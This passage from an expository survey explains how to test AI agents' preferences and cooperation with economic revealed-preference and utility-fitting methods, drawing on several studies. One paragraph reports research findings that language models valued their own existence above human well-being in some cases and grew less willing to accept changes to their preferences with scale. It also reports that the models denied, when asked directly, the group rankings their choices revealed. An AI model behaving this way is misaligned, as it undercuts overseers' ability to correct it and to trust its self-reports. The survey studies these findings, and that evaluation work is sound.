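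These budgets also involve no risk, whereas an assistant choosing a slot usually doesn't know what the other will do, so its choices depend on its beliefs as well as its utilities. Andrews describes a stricter condition for choices among bets, from Echenique and Saito (2015). The choices satisfy this condition exactly when a single set of probabilities and a single concave utility function for money could explain all of them. Andrews found no published test of a language model against it.

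### Fitting utilities to pairwise choices

Many outcomes have no natural price, so an evaluator who wants to compare "firm B loses its data" with "firm A misses a deadline" can ask the agent which it prefers. The answers may vary between trials, so the usual models predict how often the agent chooses each option.

The model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone treats the utility of each outcome as varying from trial to trial around a mean μ with variance σ², following a normal distribution. The probability of choosing x over y is then

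P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Equal means give 0.5, and a value of 1 inside the brackets gives 0.84. The logit model has a similar shape:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_x − V_y))).

Here V is the utility of each option. Software adjusts the utilities until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones.

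A good fit is informative because the models can fail to fit. Suppose an assistant prefers "3 jobs for each firm" to "5 for mine and none for theirs" in 75% of trials, and prefers "5 for mine and none for theirs" to "1 job each" in 75%. In the logit model, the two odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1, so the assistant should prefer 3 jobs each to 1 job each 90% of the time. Thurstone's model with equal variances predicts 91%. If the true figure is 60%, neither model can fit all three results, whatever utilities and variances the evaluator tries.

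In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied Thurstone's model to 23 language models' choices between pairs of outcomes. The pairs came from 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. By default, their method selects about 9,000 of the roughly 125,000 possible pairs, concentrating on informative ones. They asked each model about each selected pair 20 times, ten in each order, then tested whether the fitted utilities predicted its preferences in pairs left out of the fitting.

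For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted 92.0% of these preferences, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. More capable models generally had more predictable preferences, and for the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. The larger models' preferences between gambles were also closer to what expected utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems that emerge with scale.

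Mazeika and colleagues found some of these values disturbing. The rates at which models would trade one thing for another implied that they valued some human populations above others, and in some cases their own existence above human well-being. When asked directly, the models denied ranking groups of people. Larger models had more similar utilities and were less willing to accept big changes to their preferences. The researchers also changed a small Llama model's utilities by training it on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%.

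Doing better than random answers is weak evidence that models have value systems. Averaging over the two orders of the options can also hide inconsistency. An assistant that always chooses the first option picks each outcome in half the trials, and Thurstone's model fits this perfectly by giving all outcomes the same utility. The strength of GPT-4o's preferences helps to rule this out. It chose its preferred option in 90.3% of trials on average, so at most about a fifth of its comparisons could have been evenly split.

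A harder problem is that the held-out pairs use the same 500 descriptions as the fitted pairs. Accurate predictions show that the preferences are consistent across those descriptions, but not that the preferences would change sensibly if the outcomes changed.

### Making an outcome better or worse

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether an assistant's choices fit any utility function by varying the outcomes. If an assistant prefers a reserved slot on the machine to a software upgrade, and a better slot to the original one, it should also prefer the better slot to the upgrade. If it prefers the upgrade to the better slot, its preferences are circular.

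The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. After checking that the steps were in a clear order, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. They compared every step with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, and recorded how often the model chose the step. A ladder passed against a given outcome if this rate never fell from one step to the next better one.

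On average, the models passed 59.5% of these comparisons, although they ordered two steps of the same ladder correctly 97.3% of the time when asked directly. Bigger models didn't reliably do better, as the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show.

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

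Letting these models reason before answering helped more than making them larger, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid's pass rate fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning.

The pass rate is hard to interpret because each curve rests on 140 answers, and a single stray one can make it fail. An agent that preferred every step of a ladder to the other outcome, but gave the wrong answer 1% of the time, would pass only about 31% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so random errors should have been rare. But a trivial dip still fails a curve just as a complete reversal does. The models did much better on the other measures. On average, the best-fitting curve that never falls explained 93% of the variation, and a step's position usually helped predict held-out choices.

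The measure is also lenient in that a flat line passes, so an agent that ignored the differences between the steps could get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its choices showed a statistically reliable trend along the ladder in only 58.0% of comparisons, the lowest share of any model. It had also written the ladders, which may have given it an advantage.

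The experiment gives good reason to doubt that the fit Mazeika and colleagues found extends to nearby outcomes without contradictions. It doesn't show that the models lack preferences, or how large the contradictions are. The comparison of model sizes relies on only a few models, and Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

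### Consistent about content, sensitive to presentation

Researchers can sometimes observe a model's strength of preference without asking repeatedly. Before a language model produces a word, it gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a numerical score called a logit. The probability of choosing token i is

P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ),

where u_i is its logit and τ is the temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly a logit choice model. If the model must answer "A" or "B", the gap between the two logits shows how strongly it favours one label. Whether this gap reflects a stable preference for what the label stands for is something they had to test.

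They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent. For open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, they read the logits. For the others, they estimated probabilities mostly from repeated answers. They then fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. A second parameter, κ, measures how strongly a difference in V affects the model's choice.

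Suppose a safe portfolio has a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%. An agent prefers the risky one if β is below 6/908, or about 0.0066. The estimated β is 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. With their estimated values of κ and a temperature of 1, the fitted model predicts that Qwen would take the risky portfolio about 73% of the time and Ministral about 40%. All twelve models were risk-averse, and their β values varied by a factor of nearly four.

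The models were highly consistent about returns and risks. All of them favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Their preferences changed smoothly as portfolios changed, and preference cycles were rare for most models. But features that should not matter often affected their answers. The table shows results for six of the models, where 1 is a perfect score.

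| Model | No cycles | Treats identical options alike | Ignores an irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

In the second test, both labels described the same portfolio. A model should choose each label half the time, but several models almost always chose the same label. In the third, Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio worse than both originals, which should not change the odds of choosing one original over the other. A score of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of 3, and Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15.

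As Buchanan and Foster argue, position bias has no economic consequence when the options are identical, because the model gets the same portfolio either way. But their results show that it also affects choices between different portfolios. Among the seven open-weight models, position alone determined the answer in none of the pairs where one portfolio was clearly better, 14% of those that traded return against risk, and 42% of those where the options had nearly equal utility. Choices between one's own interests and another's are often close in this way, so an evaluator of cooperation would need to present every choice in both orders and report how often the answer changes.

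Wording affected the estimates too. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact format, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002. The change in Llama's β is slightly larger than the biggest gap between any two models under the standard wording, so comparisons of models' risk aversion mean little unless they specify the prompt.

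The method seems sound when a stable preference exists. Buchanan and Foster trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have a β of 0.0001 or 0.0045, then estimated β from new choices and got 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both trained models also treated identical options almost alike. The unstable estimates for the original models therefore probably reflect the models' behaviour rather than a faulty estimator.

The models gave these one-word answers, mostly about portfolios, without reasoning first, so the answers may not predict what an agent does after thinking. Asking for reasoning doesn't reliably fix position bias. In a check on four of the smaller models, it increased the estimated bias in three and reversed its direction in the fourth.

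### What a passing result means

If an agent passes a demanding version of these tests, some utility function could describe the choices it made, but the agent need not have any goals. A ten-line script that spends half its tokens on each firm, whatever the prices, satisfies GARP. Its choices match those of an agent that maximises the Nash product (here, the product of the two firms' hours), even though the script never uses the hours in its calculations.

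Training can also produce consistency directly, and Andrews proposes doing this with a penalty of 1 − CCEI. As Andrews stresses, a perfectly consistent model could still have terrible objectives, so consistency is no evidence that an agent is cooperative.

Nor is the utility function unique, which matters as soon as an evaluator uses it to predict something. Take the consistent assistant that chose (4, 3) at prices 1 and 2, and (3, 4) at prices 2 and 1. Writing a for its own firm's hours and b for firm B's, both of these functions fit:

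- the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b (which ranks the chosen bundles equal first with some others);
- −(a^−1.41 + b^−1.41).

Now suppose firm B's hours cost 4 tokens and firm A's cost 1. An assistant with the first function would buy (10, 0), giving firm B nothing, while one with the second would buy about (3.1, 1.7). Testing the assistant on that budget would rule out at least one of the functions, and more varied budgets would narrow the range further. The remaining functions may or may not predict choices outside the test.

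Offering more budgets of this kind leaves some ambiguities unresolved. An assistant that spends every token on its own firm might not care about firm B, or it might want firm B to have fewer hours. In either case, it would spend everything on its own firm at any prices. To tell the two motives apart, the evaluator needs to offer a different kind of choice, such as one where the assistant can give up some of its own hours to take hours away from firm B.

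## Estimating how much an agent cares about others

To measure how much an assistant cares about firm B, the evaluator assumes a form for the assistant's utility function and finds the parameter values that best fit the assistant's choices.

### A weight on the other's payoff

The simplest model is the one used earlier for the shared machine:

U = own payoff + w × other's payoff

Suppose the assistant can give up c of its own payoff to give the other party b. If w is the weight it puts on the other party's payoff, giving raises its utility when wb > c, or equivalently when w > c/b. So if the assistant maximizes its utility, giving implies that w is at least c/b, and refusing implies that w is at most c/b.

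| Offer | Price of giving | Choice | Limit on w |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay 1 to give 4 | 0.25 | gives | at least 0.25 |
| pay 1 to give 2 | 0.5 | gives | at least 0.5 |
| pay 0.8 to give 1 | 0.8 | refuses | at most 0.8 |

So w lies between 0.5 and 0.8. When the assistant yields to a claimer on the shared machine, it gives up 1 job and the other firm gains 4. This is the same trade as the first offer, so the assistant should yield. But when it yields to a yielder, it gives up 2 jobs and the other firm gains 3. The ratio of jobs given up to jobs gained is then 2/3, which is inside the range for w, so the estimate doesn't predict what the assistant will do. The evaluator could find out by offering it the chance to give up 2 jobs so that the other firm gains 3. In general, it makes sense to concentrate the offers around the ratios the agent will face in use.

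Psychologists express the same quantity as an angle, called social value orientation, whose tangent is w. A selfish agent has an angle of 0°, an agent that values both payoffs equally has an angle of 45°, and a spiteful agent has a negative angle. An agent that cares only about the other party has an angle of 90°, which no finite w can represent. The range of w from 0.5 to 0.8 corresponds to about 27° to 39°, and the threshold of 2/3 to about 34°.

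The angle can also be used in a more efficient test, in which the agent chooses any point on a circle centred at zero, with its own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The agent's utility is highest at the point that lies at its own angle. With a radius of 100, for example, an agent with w = 0.5 would choose about 89 for itself and 45 for the other. One such choice gives an estimate of w rather than only a limit, as a yes-or-no offer does.

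### Concern that depends on who is ahead

A constant weight implies that the assistant is equally generous to firms that are richer and poorer than its own. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt dropped this assumption in their 1999 model of inequity aversion:

U = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the agent's own payoff and y is the other's. The parameter α measures how much the agent dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. The agent behaves as if w were β/(1 − β) when it is ahead and −α/(1 + α) when it is behind. If α is positive, an agent that is behind would therefore give up some of its own payoff to reduce the other's.

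If the assistant in the example was ahead throughout, its three choices imply that β is between 1/3 and 4/9. Against a yielder, claiming is worth 5 − 5β and yielding is worth 3, so it yields if β is above 0.4. That threshold is inside the range, so the choices again don't determine whether it yields. Against a claimer, it never yields, because yielding would leave it with 0 jobs and the other with 5, while claiming would give them 1 each. The two models therefore fit the same three choices but make opposite predictions about how the assistant treats a claimer. The evaluator can distinguish them by repeating the offer to pay 1 to give 4 when both parties start with the same amount. An assistant with a constant weight of at least 0.5 would accept, while an inequity-averse one would refuse because it would fall behind.

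Researchers often estimate α and β from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. If the other rejects, both get nothing. A responder who is indifferent between accepting and rejecting a share s (less than half) has α = s/(1 − 2s), so an indifference threshold of 30% gives an α of 0.75. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates α for language models from this threshold and β from their average offer. It gives typical human values of about 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β.

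The estimate of β is less convincing, because a selfish proposer that expects the responder to reject anything below 40% will also offer 40%. A dictator game removes this motive because the recipient cannot reject the offer. However, *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) points out that standard dictator games have a fixed total, so they cannot separate altruism from social comparison. Every dollar a richer player gives away helps the recipient by one dollar and narrows the gap by two, so either motive could explain the gift.

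### What if everyone did the same?

An agent might also yield without caring about the other's payoff. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull described an agent they call *homo moralis*, which partly evaluates an action by asking what would happen if everyone acted that way:

U = (1 − κ) × own payoff given what the other is expected to do + κ × own payoff if the other did the same

With κ = 0, the assistant is purely self-interested. Suppose it must either yield or claim outright. If the other party yields, yielding is worth 3 to the assistant and claiming is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, so the assistant yields when κ is above 1/2. If the other party claims, yielding is worth 3κ and claiming is worth 1, so the assistant yields when κ is above 1/3.

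| Model | Yields to a yielder if | Yields to a claimer if |
|---|---|---|
| constant weight | w > 2/3 | w > 1/4 |
| inequity aversion | β > 2/5 | never |
| homo moralis | κ > 1/2 | κ > 1/3 |

The evaluator can distinguish a homo moralis assistant from an altruistic or inequity-averse one by changing an outcome that cannot occur. Suppose the other assistant has already committed to yielding, so the two cannot both claim, and an upgrade raises the result of both claiming from 1 job each to 2.5. An altruistic or inequity-averse assistant has no reason to change its choice. For homo moralis with κ = 0.6, the upgrade raises the value of claiming from 2.6 to 3.5, so it switches from yielding to claiming.

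### Varying the price of giving

The standard method for fitting such models comes from *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002). The researchers gave 176 economics students a series of dictator games in which tokens could be worth different amounts to the giver and the recipient. In one question, students divided 60 tokens worth 1 point each if kept and 2 points each if passed on, with each point worth 10 cents. Students answered eight or eleven questions, and the researchers carried out one randomly selected choice from each student.

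Nearly all the students chose consistently enough for a utility function to fit, but they had very different utility functions. About 23% always kept everything. Another 14% always equalised the two payoffs, and 6% gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them, which maximises the total. Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest of these three types and fitted a utility function to each group:

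U = (a x^ρ + (1 − a) y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter a measures selfishness, and ρ measures how willing the person is to trade one payoff for the other. With ρ = 1, this is the constant-weight model with w = (1 − a)/a. As ρ becomes very negative, the person cares only about the smaller payoff. The table shows the share of tokens each group would keep, calculated from the estimated parameters.

| Group | Price of giving 0.5 | Price 1 | Price 2 |
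|---|---|---|---|
| mostly selfish | 87% | 95% | 98% |
| mostly equalising | 66% | 62% | 57% |
| mostly maximising the total | 38% | 72% | 91% |

In the ordinary dictator game, the price of giving is 1, and the two unselfish groups differ by only 10 percentage points. At the other prices they differ by about 30, and they respond to price in opposite directions. When giving is cheap, people who want equal payoffs can reach them by giving fewer tokens, so they keep more. An evaluator who tested an assistant at a single price could easily mistake one type for the other.

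Andreoni and Miller also tested for spite, which ordinary budgets cannot distinguish from indifference. They fixed the division of tokens and let 34 students choose how much each token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. In one question, the student had 10 tokens and the other person had 130. Lowering the value cost the other person 13 times as much as it cost the student, so in the constant-weight model only someone with w below −1/13 would do it. Seven students lowered the value, but only one did when the student had the 130 tokens. This pattern fits a dislike of being behind better than a general wish to harm others.

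### What the method finds in language models

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, estimated α, β and κ together from three games: the ultimatum game, a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. They ran 50 sessions with GPT-4o, an older model, and compared its choices with published data from 112 people. When moving first in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time and people 30%. When moving second, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time if the first player had cooperated and 2% if the first player had defected.

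Lu and colleagues then trained two copies of GPT-4o on 400 worked examples each. One copy's examples came from a purely selfish utility function, and the other's came from homo moralis with κ = 0.5. They then estimated the parameters again from new sessions of the three games. The training targets are in brackets.

| Parameter | People | GPT-4o | Selfish copy | Moral copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (dislikes being behind) | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.03 (0) | −0.01 (0) |
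| β (dislikes being ahead) | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 (0) | 0.44 (0) |
| κ (what if everyone did so) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 (0) | 0.41 (0.5) |

The form of the model matters because no constant weight w on the other player's points fits GPT-4o's choices in one version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 45 points if both cooperate and 15 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 10. After the first player cooperated, GPT-4o usually gave up 45 points to give the other player 35 more, which requires a w of at least 1.29. But it nearly always refused to give up 5 points to give the other player 75 more after the first player defected, which requires a w below 0.07.

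Inequity aversion fits both, since cooperating with a defector would leave GPT-4o with a much lower payoff than the defector. But reciprocity, which means rewarding cooperation and punishing defection, fits both too. An evaluator could distinguish the two motives by using a coin toss to choose the first move. The payoffs would be the same, so an inequity-averse agent would behave as before, while a reciprocal agent would have nobody to reward or punish.

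The exact value of β also deserves little confidence. At those payoffs, a second mover motivated only by inequity aversion returns cooperation if β is above (90 − 45)/(90 − 10), or about 0.56. GPT-4o did so 90% of the time, and at least 98% of the time at the five other sets of payoffs, where cooperating required a lower β. If this model is right, β must therefore be high, but GPT-4o refused too rarely for its choices to show how high. Taken literally, 0.61 means that GPT-4o, when ahead, would give up a point to give the other player only 0.64, a trade it was never offered.

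The trained copies are a useful check because the researchers knew what they had tried to teach. Training moved most of the estimates in the expected direction, but the selfish copy ended up with nearly the same β as people and a κ further from its target than before. Lu and colleagues suggest that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to act as it does, but this doesn't fit the selfish copy well. That copy always cooperated when moving first and never when moving second, yet it put the chance of others cooperating at about 50% in both roles.

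A mistake seems more likely. At one set of payoffs (90, 65, 25 and 10 points), the selfish copy's stated beliefs imply that it would earn about 36 points by cooperating first and about 56 by defecting, but it cooperated every time. Lu and colleagues suspect this came from the training examples, many of which had cooperation as the best first move. In the fitted model, such a habit can only appear as concern for others, moral reasoning or random noise, so a habit learned from selfish examples can raise the estimates of β and κ. Lu and colleagues treat the parameters as summaries of behaviour, not as measurements of GPT-4o's internal preferences.

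### Inferring intentions from a series of moves

Outside these games, agents rarely face a single choice marked "cooperate". *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues, 2016) studied people moving around a small grid. Each player earned 10 points for reaching a square of their own colour and lost 1 point for every attempted move. The round ended as soon as either player reached their square, so both could score only by arriving on the same turn.

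Their model uses inverse planning, as in the helping and hindering experiments, to infer whether a player is cooperating or competing. A cooperative player plans as if a single mind controlled both players and valued both scores. A competitive player looks for the best route to its own goal, given what it expects the other to do. Bayes' rule then gives

P(intention | moves) ∝ P(moves | intention) × P(intention).

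Suppose a player is equally likely to be cooperative or competitive. If a cooperative player would step aside 90% of the time and a competitive one 10% of the time, seeing the player step aside raises the probability that it is cooperative from 50% to 90%. If stepping aside also takes the player toward its own goal, both types would do it equally often, so the move would not be evidence of either intention.

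About 50 pairs of people played each of four games for 30 rounds. The model used each pair's earlier rounds to predict whether both would reach their goals in the next one. Across pairs, its predicted rates of cooperation correlated at 0.96 or 0.97 with the actual rates in every game. Versions that assumed everyone always cooperated, or always competed, did worse, and their correlations were close to zero in one social dilemma. This is good evidence that people switch between cooperating and competing, but weaker evidence that the model identifies their intentions correctly. Pairs that cooperate in one round may continue in the next, and the comparison did not include a rule that predicts pairs will keep doing what they did before.

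The model also estimates a weight, but this weight measures how much the pair favours one player over the other. In one game, one player has to walk around the other and earns 7 points while the other earns 9. If the same player keeps walking around, the model infers that the pair has settled on a convention that favours the other player. An evaluator looking only at the payoffs might mistake this convention for generosity.

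Reciprocity needs a separate model because a reciprocator's concern for a partner depends on what it believes about that partner. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) simulates agents that value a partner's payoff in proportion to their belief that the partner is also a reciprocator. These agents must distinguish other reciprocators from selfish agents and from altruists, who always value their own and their partner's payoffs equally. In one of the games, a player can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the partner 3.

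The table illustrates the inference with the simulations' prior of 50% for a reciprocator and 25% for each other type. It assumes that agents do the opposite of what they intend 10% of the time and that reciprocators copy their partner's last choice.

| Observed choice | Altruist | Reciprocator | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives to a partner that gave | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| gives to a partner that kept | 75% | 17% | 8% |
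| keeps after the partner gave | 8% | 17% | 75% |
| keeps after the partner kept | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Reciprocators give to generous partners and refuse selfish ones, so the first choice is poor evidence of altruism and the second is poor evidence of selfishness. In the simulations, reciprocators recognised selfish partners within a few rounds but took longer to tell altruists from other reciprocators, because both types kept giving. The reciprocators learned faster when they could watch everyone's choices, since only altruists kept giving to agents known to be selfish. An evaluator can create this situation by pairing an assistant with a partner that never gives.

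An agent could also estimate its partner's weight from the average reward the agent has received. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* proposes choosing the weight that would produce that average. This avoids interpreting individual moves, but an altruistic partner who plays badly could produce the same average as a selfish one who plays well. The thesis does not test the proposal.

### Why the same behaviour fits many preferences

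All these methods are forms of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards an agent might be pursuing from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If an assistant always yields, any weight above 2/3 explains it equally well. So does indifference between all outcomes, which fits any behaviour. Watching the assistant yield another thousand times would not narrow the possibilities.

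The inferred reward also depends on how rational the evaluator assumes the agent to be, a problem that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann analysed. A perfect planner with w = 0.7 always yields on the shared machine, but so does a selfish agent that reliably picks its worst option. The second explanation sounds absurd, but milder versions matter in practice. In the logit model, the probability that an assistant accepts an offer to give is

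P(gives) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(wb − c))),

where k measures how reliably it picks the option with the higher utility. Take the three answers from the start of this section. If k = 10, a weight of 0.65 makes them about 6.5 times as likely as a weight of 1 does. If k = 1, the weight of 1 makes them about 1.2 times as likely as the weight of 0.65. With an unreliable agent, the refusal could easily have been a slip, so the same answers suggest greater concern for others.

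One remedy is to estimate k from choices that affect nobody else. If the assistant picks 5 jobs for its own firm over 3 jobs in 88% of trials, k is about 1, whatever the value of w. The evaluator can then hold k at this value when estimating w, as long as the assistant chooses about as reliably when its choices affect others.

Another approach is to jointly estimate an agent's preferences and how it makes decisions, and report the uncertainty. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fits preferences alongside five features of decision-making: how reliable the agent is, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it chooses at random. The method keeps every combination of estimates that fits the choices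 well, so if two explanations fit equally well, the estimates for both cover a wide range.

For example, suppose two players can contribute tokens to a shared pool, and each token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. A contributor loses 0.4 per token and the partner gains 0.8, so an agent that considers only the current round contributes if w is above 0.5. But if the partner copies the agent's last contribution, a selfish agent that plans ahead also contributes, because it loses 0.4 now but gains 0.8 in the next round. The two agents behave differently only in the last round, when the selfish one stops.

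To produce such contrasts, Abels and colleagues varied the payoffs, the number of rounds and the partner's behaviour across 500 scenarios per game. They repeated 100 of these ten times to measure how much the answers varied. The prompt told the agent what rule its partner would follow, so the researchers did not have to guess what the agent expected. The method still covers only the mechanisms in the model. If an assistant contributes because it thinks its instructions require it to, none of the five features describes this reason, and the estimated concern for others is likely to rise.

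### Separating altruism, reciprocity, obedience and mistakes

An assistant may yield because it is altruistic, because it is obedient, because it fails to see the selfish option, or because it expects a favour in return. The evaluator can distinguish any two of these explanations by changing one feature of the situation.

| Explanations | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| altruism or reciprocity | a single slot with an anonymous partner | the altruist yields, the reciprocator claims |
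| altruism or obedience | remove the instruction to cooperate | the altruist yields, the obedient assistant may claim |
| altruism or mistake | make yielding cost 4 jobs and give only 1 | an altruist with w below 1 claims, the mistaken assistant still yields |
| reciprocity or obedience | hide the assistant's move from its partner | the reciprocator claims, the obedient assistant yields |
| reciprocity or mistake | commit the partner to yielding whatever happens | the reciprocator claims, the mistaken assistant yields |
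| obedience or mistake | instruct the assistant to finish the most jobs for its own firm | the obedient assistant claims, the mistaken one yields |

Here a reciprocator is an assistant that yields only to gain from its partner's response. An assistant that wants to repay kindness for its own sake might also yield when its partner is committed to yielding or cannot see its move. An evaluator who suspects this motive can let a coin toss decide the partner's move, as in the test proposed for GPT-4o.

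Experiments suggest that people give more when they are observed. Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 23% on average when the price of giving was 1. Andreoni and Miller cite two other, double-blind studies, in which even the experimenter could not tell who gave what, and people gave 9.2% and 15% on average. These were separate experiments, so anonymity may not explain the whole gap. An evaluator can tell a language model that nobody will see its choice, but the model may not believe it.

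Lu and colleagues' study already includes two of these changes. Each game was a separate conversation with no memory of the others, so GPT-4o could not expect its partner to return a favour in a later game. When they changed the prompt to describe the agent as purely self-interested, it still cooperated at high rates. That counts against simple obedience to the prompt, but it fits either genuine concern for others or a fixed habit of cooperating. The test that varies how much the agent loses by giving would help distinguish these two explanations. An agent that weighs others' gains against its own losses should stop giving when its losses are large enough, whereas a habit does not imply such a stopping point.

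More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Suppose an assistant yields in 80% of ordinary slots and 50% of anonymous single slots. The hope of a returned favour might account for the 30-point difference, but something else must explain why the assistant still yields in half of the anonymous single slots. To estimate w, the evaluator should use the anonymous single slots, vary how much the assistant gives up by yielding, and leave any instruction about the other firm out of the prompt.

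## Testing a group for cooperation when every member's utility is unknown

To estimate how much weight an agent gives to others, the evaluator must assume a form for the agent's utility function. Economists have a test for groups that does not assume a form. The evaluator checks whether any set of utility functions, one for each member, would make the group's joint choices Pareto-efficient. If none would, the choices were not efficient, whatever stable preferences the members had.

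### From households to groups of agents

This test comes from household economics. A household's purchases can violate GARP even if every member chooses sensibly, because members have different tastes and their influence may change from month to month. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*, replaced the single household utility function with one for each member and required only that the household's choices be Pareto-efficient. They derived necessary and sufficient conditions for this that are similar in structure to GARP. Economists can check these conditions from prices and total purchases, without knowing who consumed what. The model also allows for shared goods and for one member's consumption affecting another.

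A model of cooperation is hard to reject when every member's utility is unknown. Suppose a couple makes two purchases. If one partner decided the first and the other decided the second, both purchases could be efficient, because any change might have been worse for whoever decided. By the same reasoning, a group of ten can't fail the test on ten observations or fewer. Cherchye and colleagues worked out the minimum number of goods and observations needed to make a rejection possible.

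*Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler, 2022) applied a later version of the economists' test to radars. *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) developed it further to detect coordination among drones. The application is military, but the mathematics covers any group that divides a limited resource. It is simpler than the general household model because each member's utility depends only on its own share.

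### The inequalities

Suppose two firms buy daytime and night-time hours on the machine from a joint budget. In each round t, the evaluator sets the prices p_t and records the bundle x_t^i that each firm i receives. Snow and Krishnamurthy define a coordinating group as one that solves this problem:

maximise Σ μ^i U^i(x^i), subject to p_t·Σ x^i ≤ 1

Here U^i is member i's utility function and μ^i is a positive weight. They scale prices so that the group's total budget is 1. According to their theorem, some set of concave utility functions fits the choices exactly when there are numbers u_t^i and positive numbers λ_t^i such that, for every member and every pair of rounds,

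u_s^i − u_t^i ≤ λ_t^i p_t·(x_s^i − x_t^i).

These are Afriat's inequalities, written once for each firm, and a linear program can check whether they have a solution. They must have one if the group is efficient. If a firm's bundle were not the best available for the tokens the group spends on that firm, the group could buy that firm a better one for the same tokens without changing anyone else's bundle.

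Take the two contradictory choices from the GARP example, but let both goods now be firm A's own. It gets 2 daytime and 4 night-time hours, written (2, 4), at prices of 1 and 2 tokens, and (4, 2) at prices of 2 and 1. Its inequalities are the same as before:

u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂.

They have no solution, so the group fails, whatever firm B received.

If the inequalities do have a solution, it also provides a utility function for each member:

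U^i(x) = the minimum over t of [u_t^i + λ_t^i p_t·(x − x_t^i)]

For example, suppose firm B makes the consistent choices from the single-agent case, (4, 3) and then (3, 4). With both u values set to 0 and both λ values set to 1, its reconstructed utility is the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, minus 10, where a is daytime hours and b is night-time hours.

Snow and Krishnamurthy use the reconstructed functions to predict how the group will respond to new prices. They maximise the weighted sum of these functions for each possible set of weights to find the efficient outcomes. They also propose estimating the weights from the group's actual response, to learn which members have priority. But doubling a member's utility function and halving its weight doesn't change any prediction, so the evaluator can't infer priority from the weights without first putting the members' utilities on a common scale.

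### The distance from efficiency

To measure how much a group that fails the test has wasted, Snow and Krishnamurthy add λ_t^i r to the right-hand side of each inequality and find the smallest r ≥ 0 for which a solution exists. In firm A's inequalities, each −2 becomes r − 2, so this distance r is 2 tokens. If prices are scaled so that firm A's 10 tokens count as 1, the distance is 0.2.

That distance is 1 minus firm A's CCEI of 0.8, and the same relation holds for any single member whose budget is scaled to 1. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2026) also connects its version of the distance, the "Pareto gap", to the CCEI.

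The choice of scale matters more in a group. If firm B also spends 10 tokens and the evaluator rescales the group's total spending of 20 tokens to equal 1, the distance is only 0.1. In a group of ten firms that each spend 10 tokens, it is 0.02, although firm A's choices are as contradictory as before. Reporting each member's distance as a share of its own spending would be clearer.

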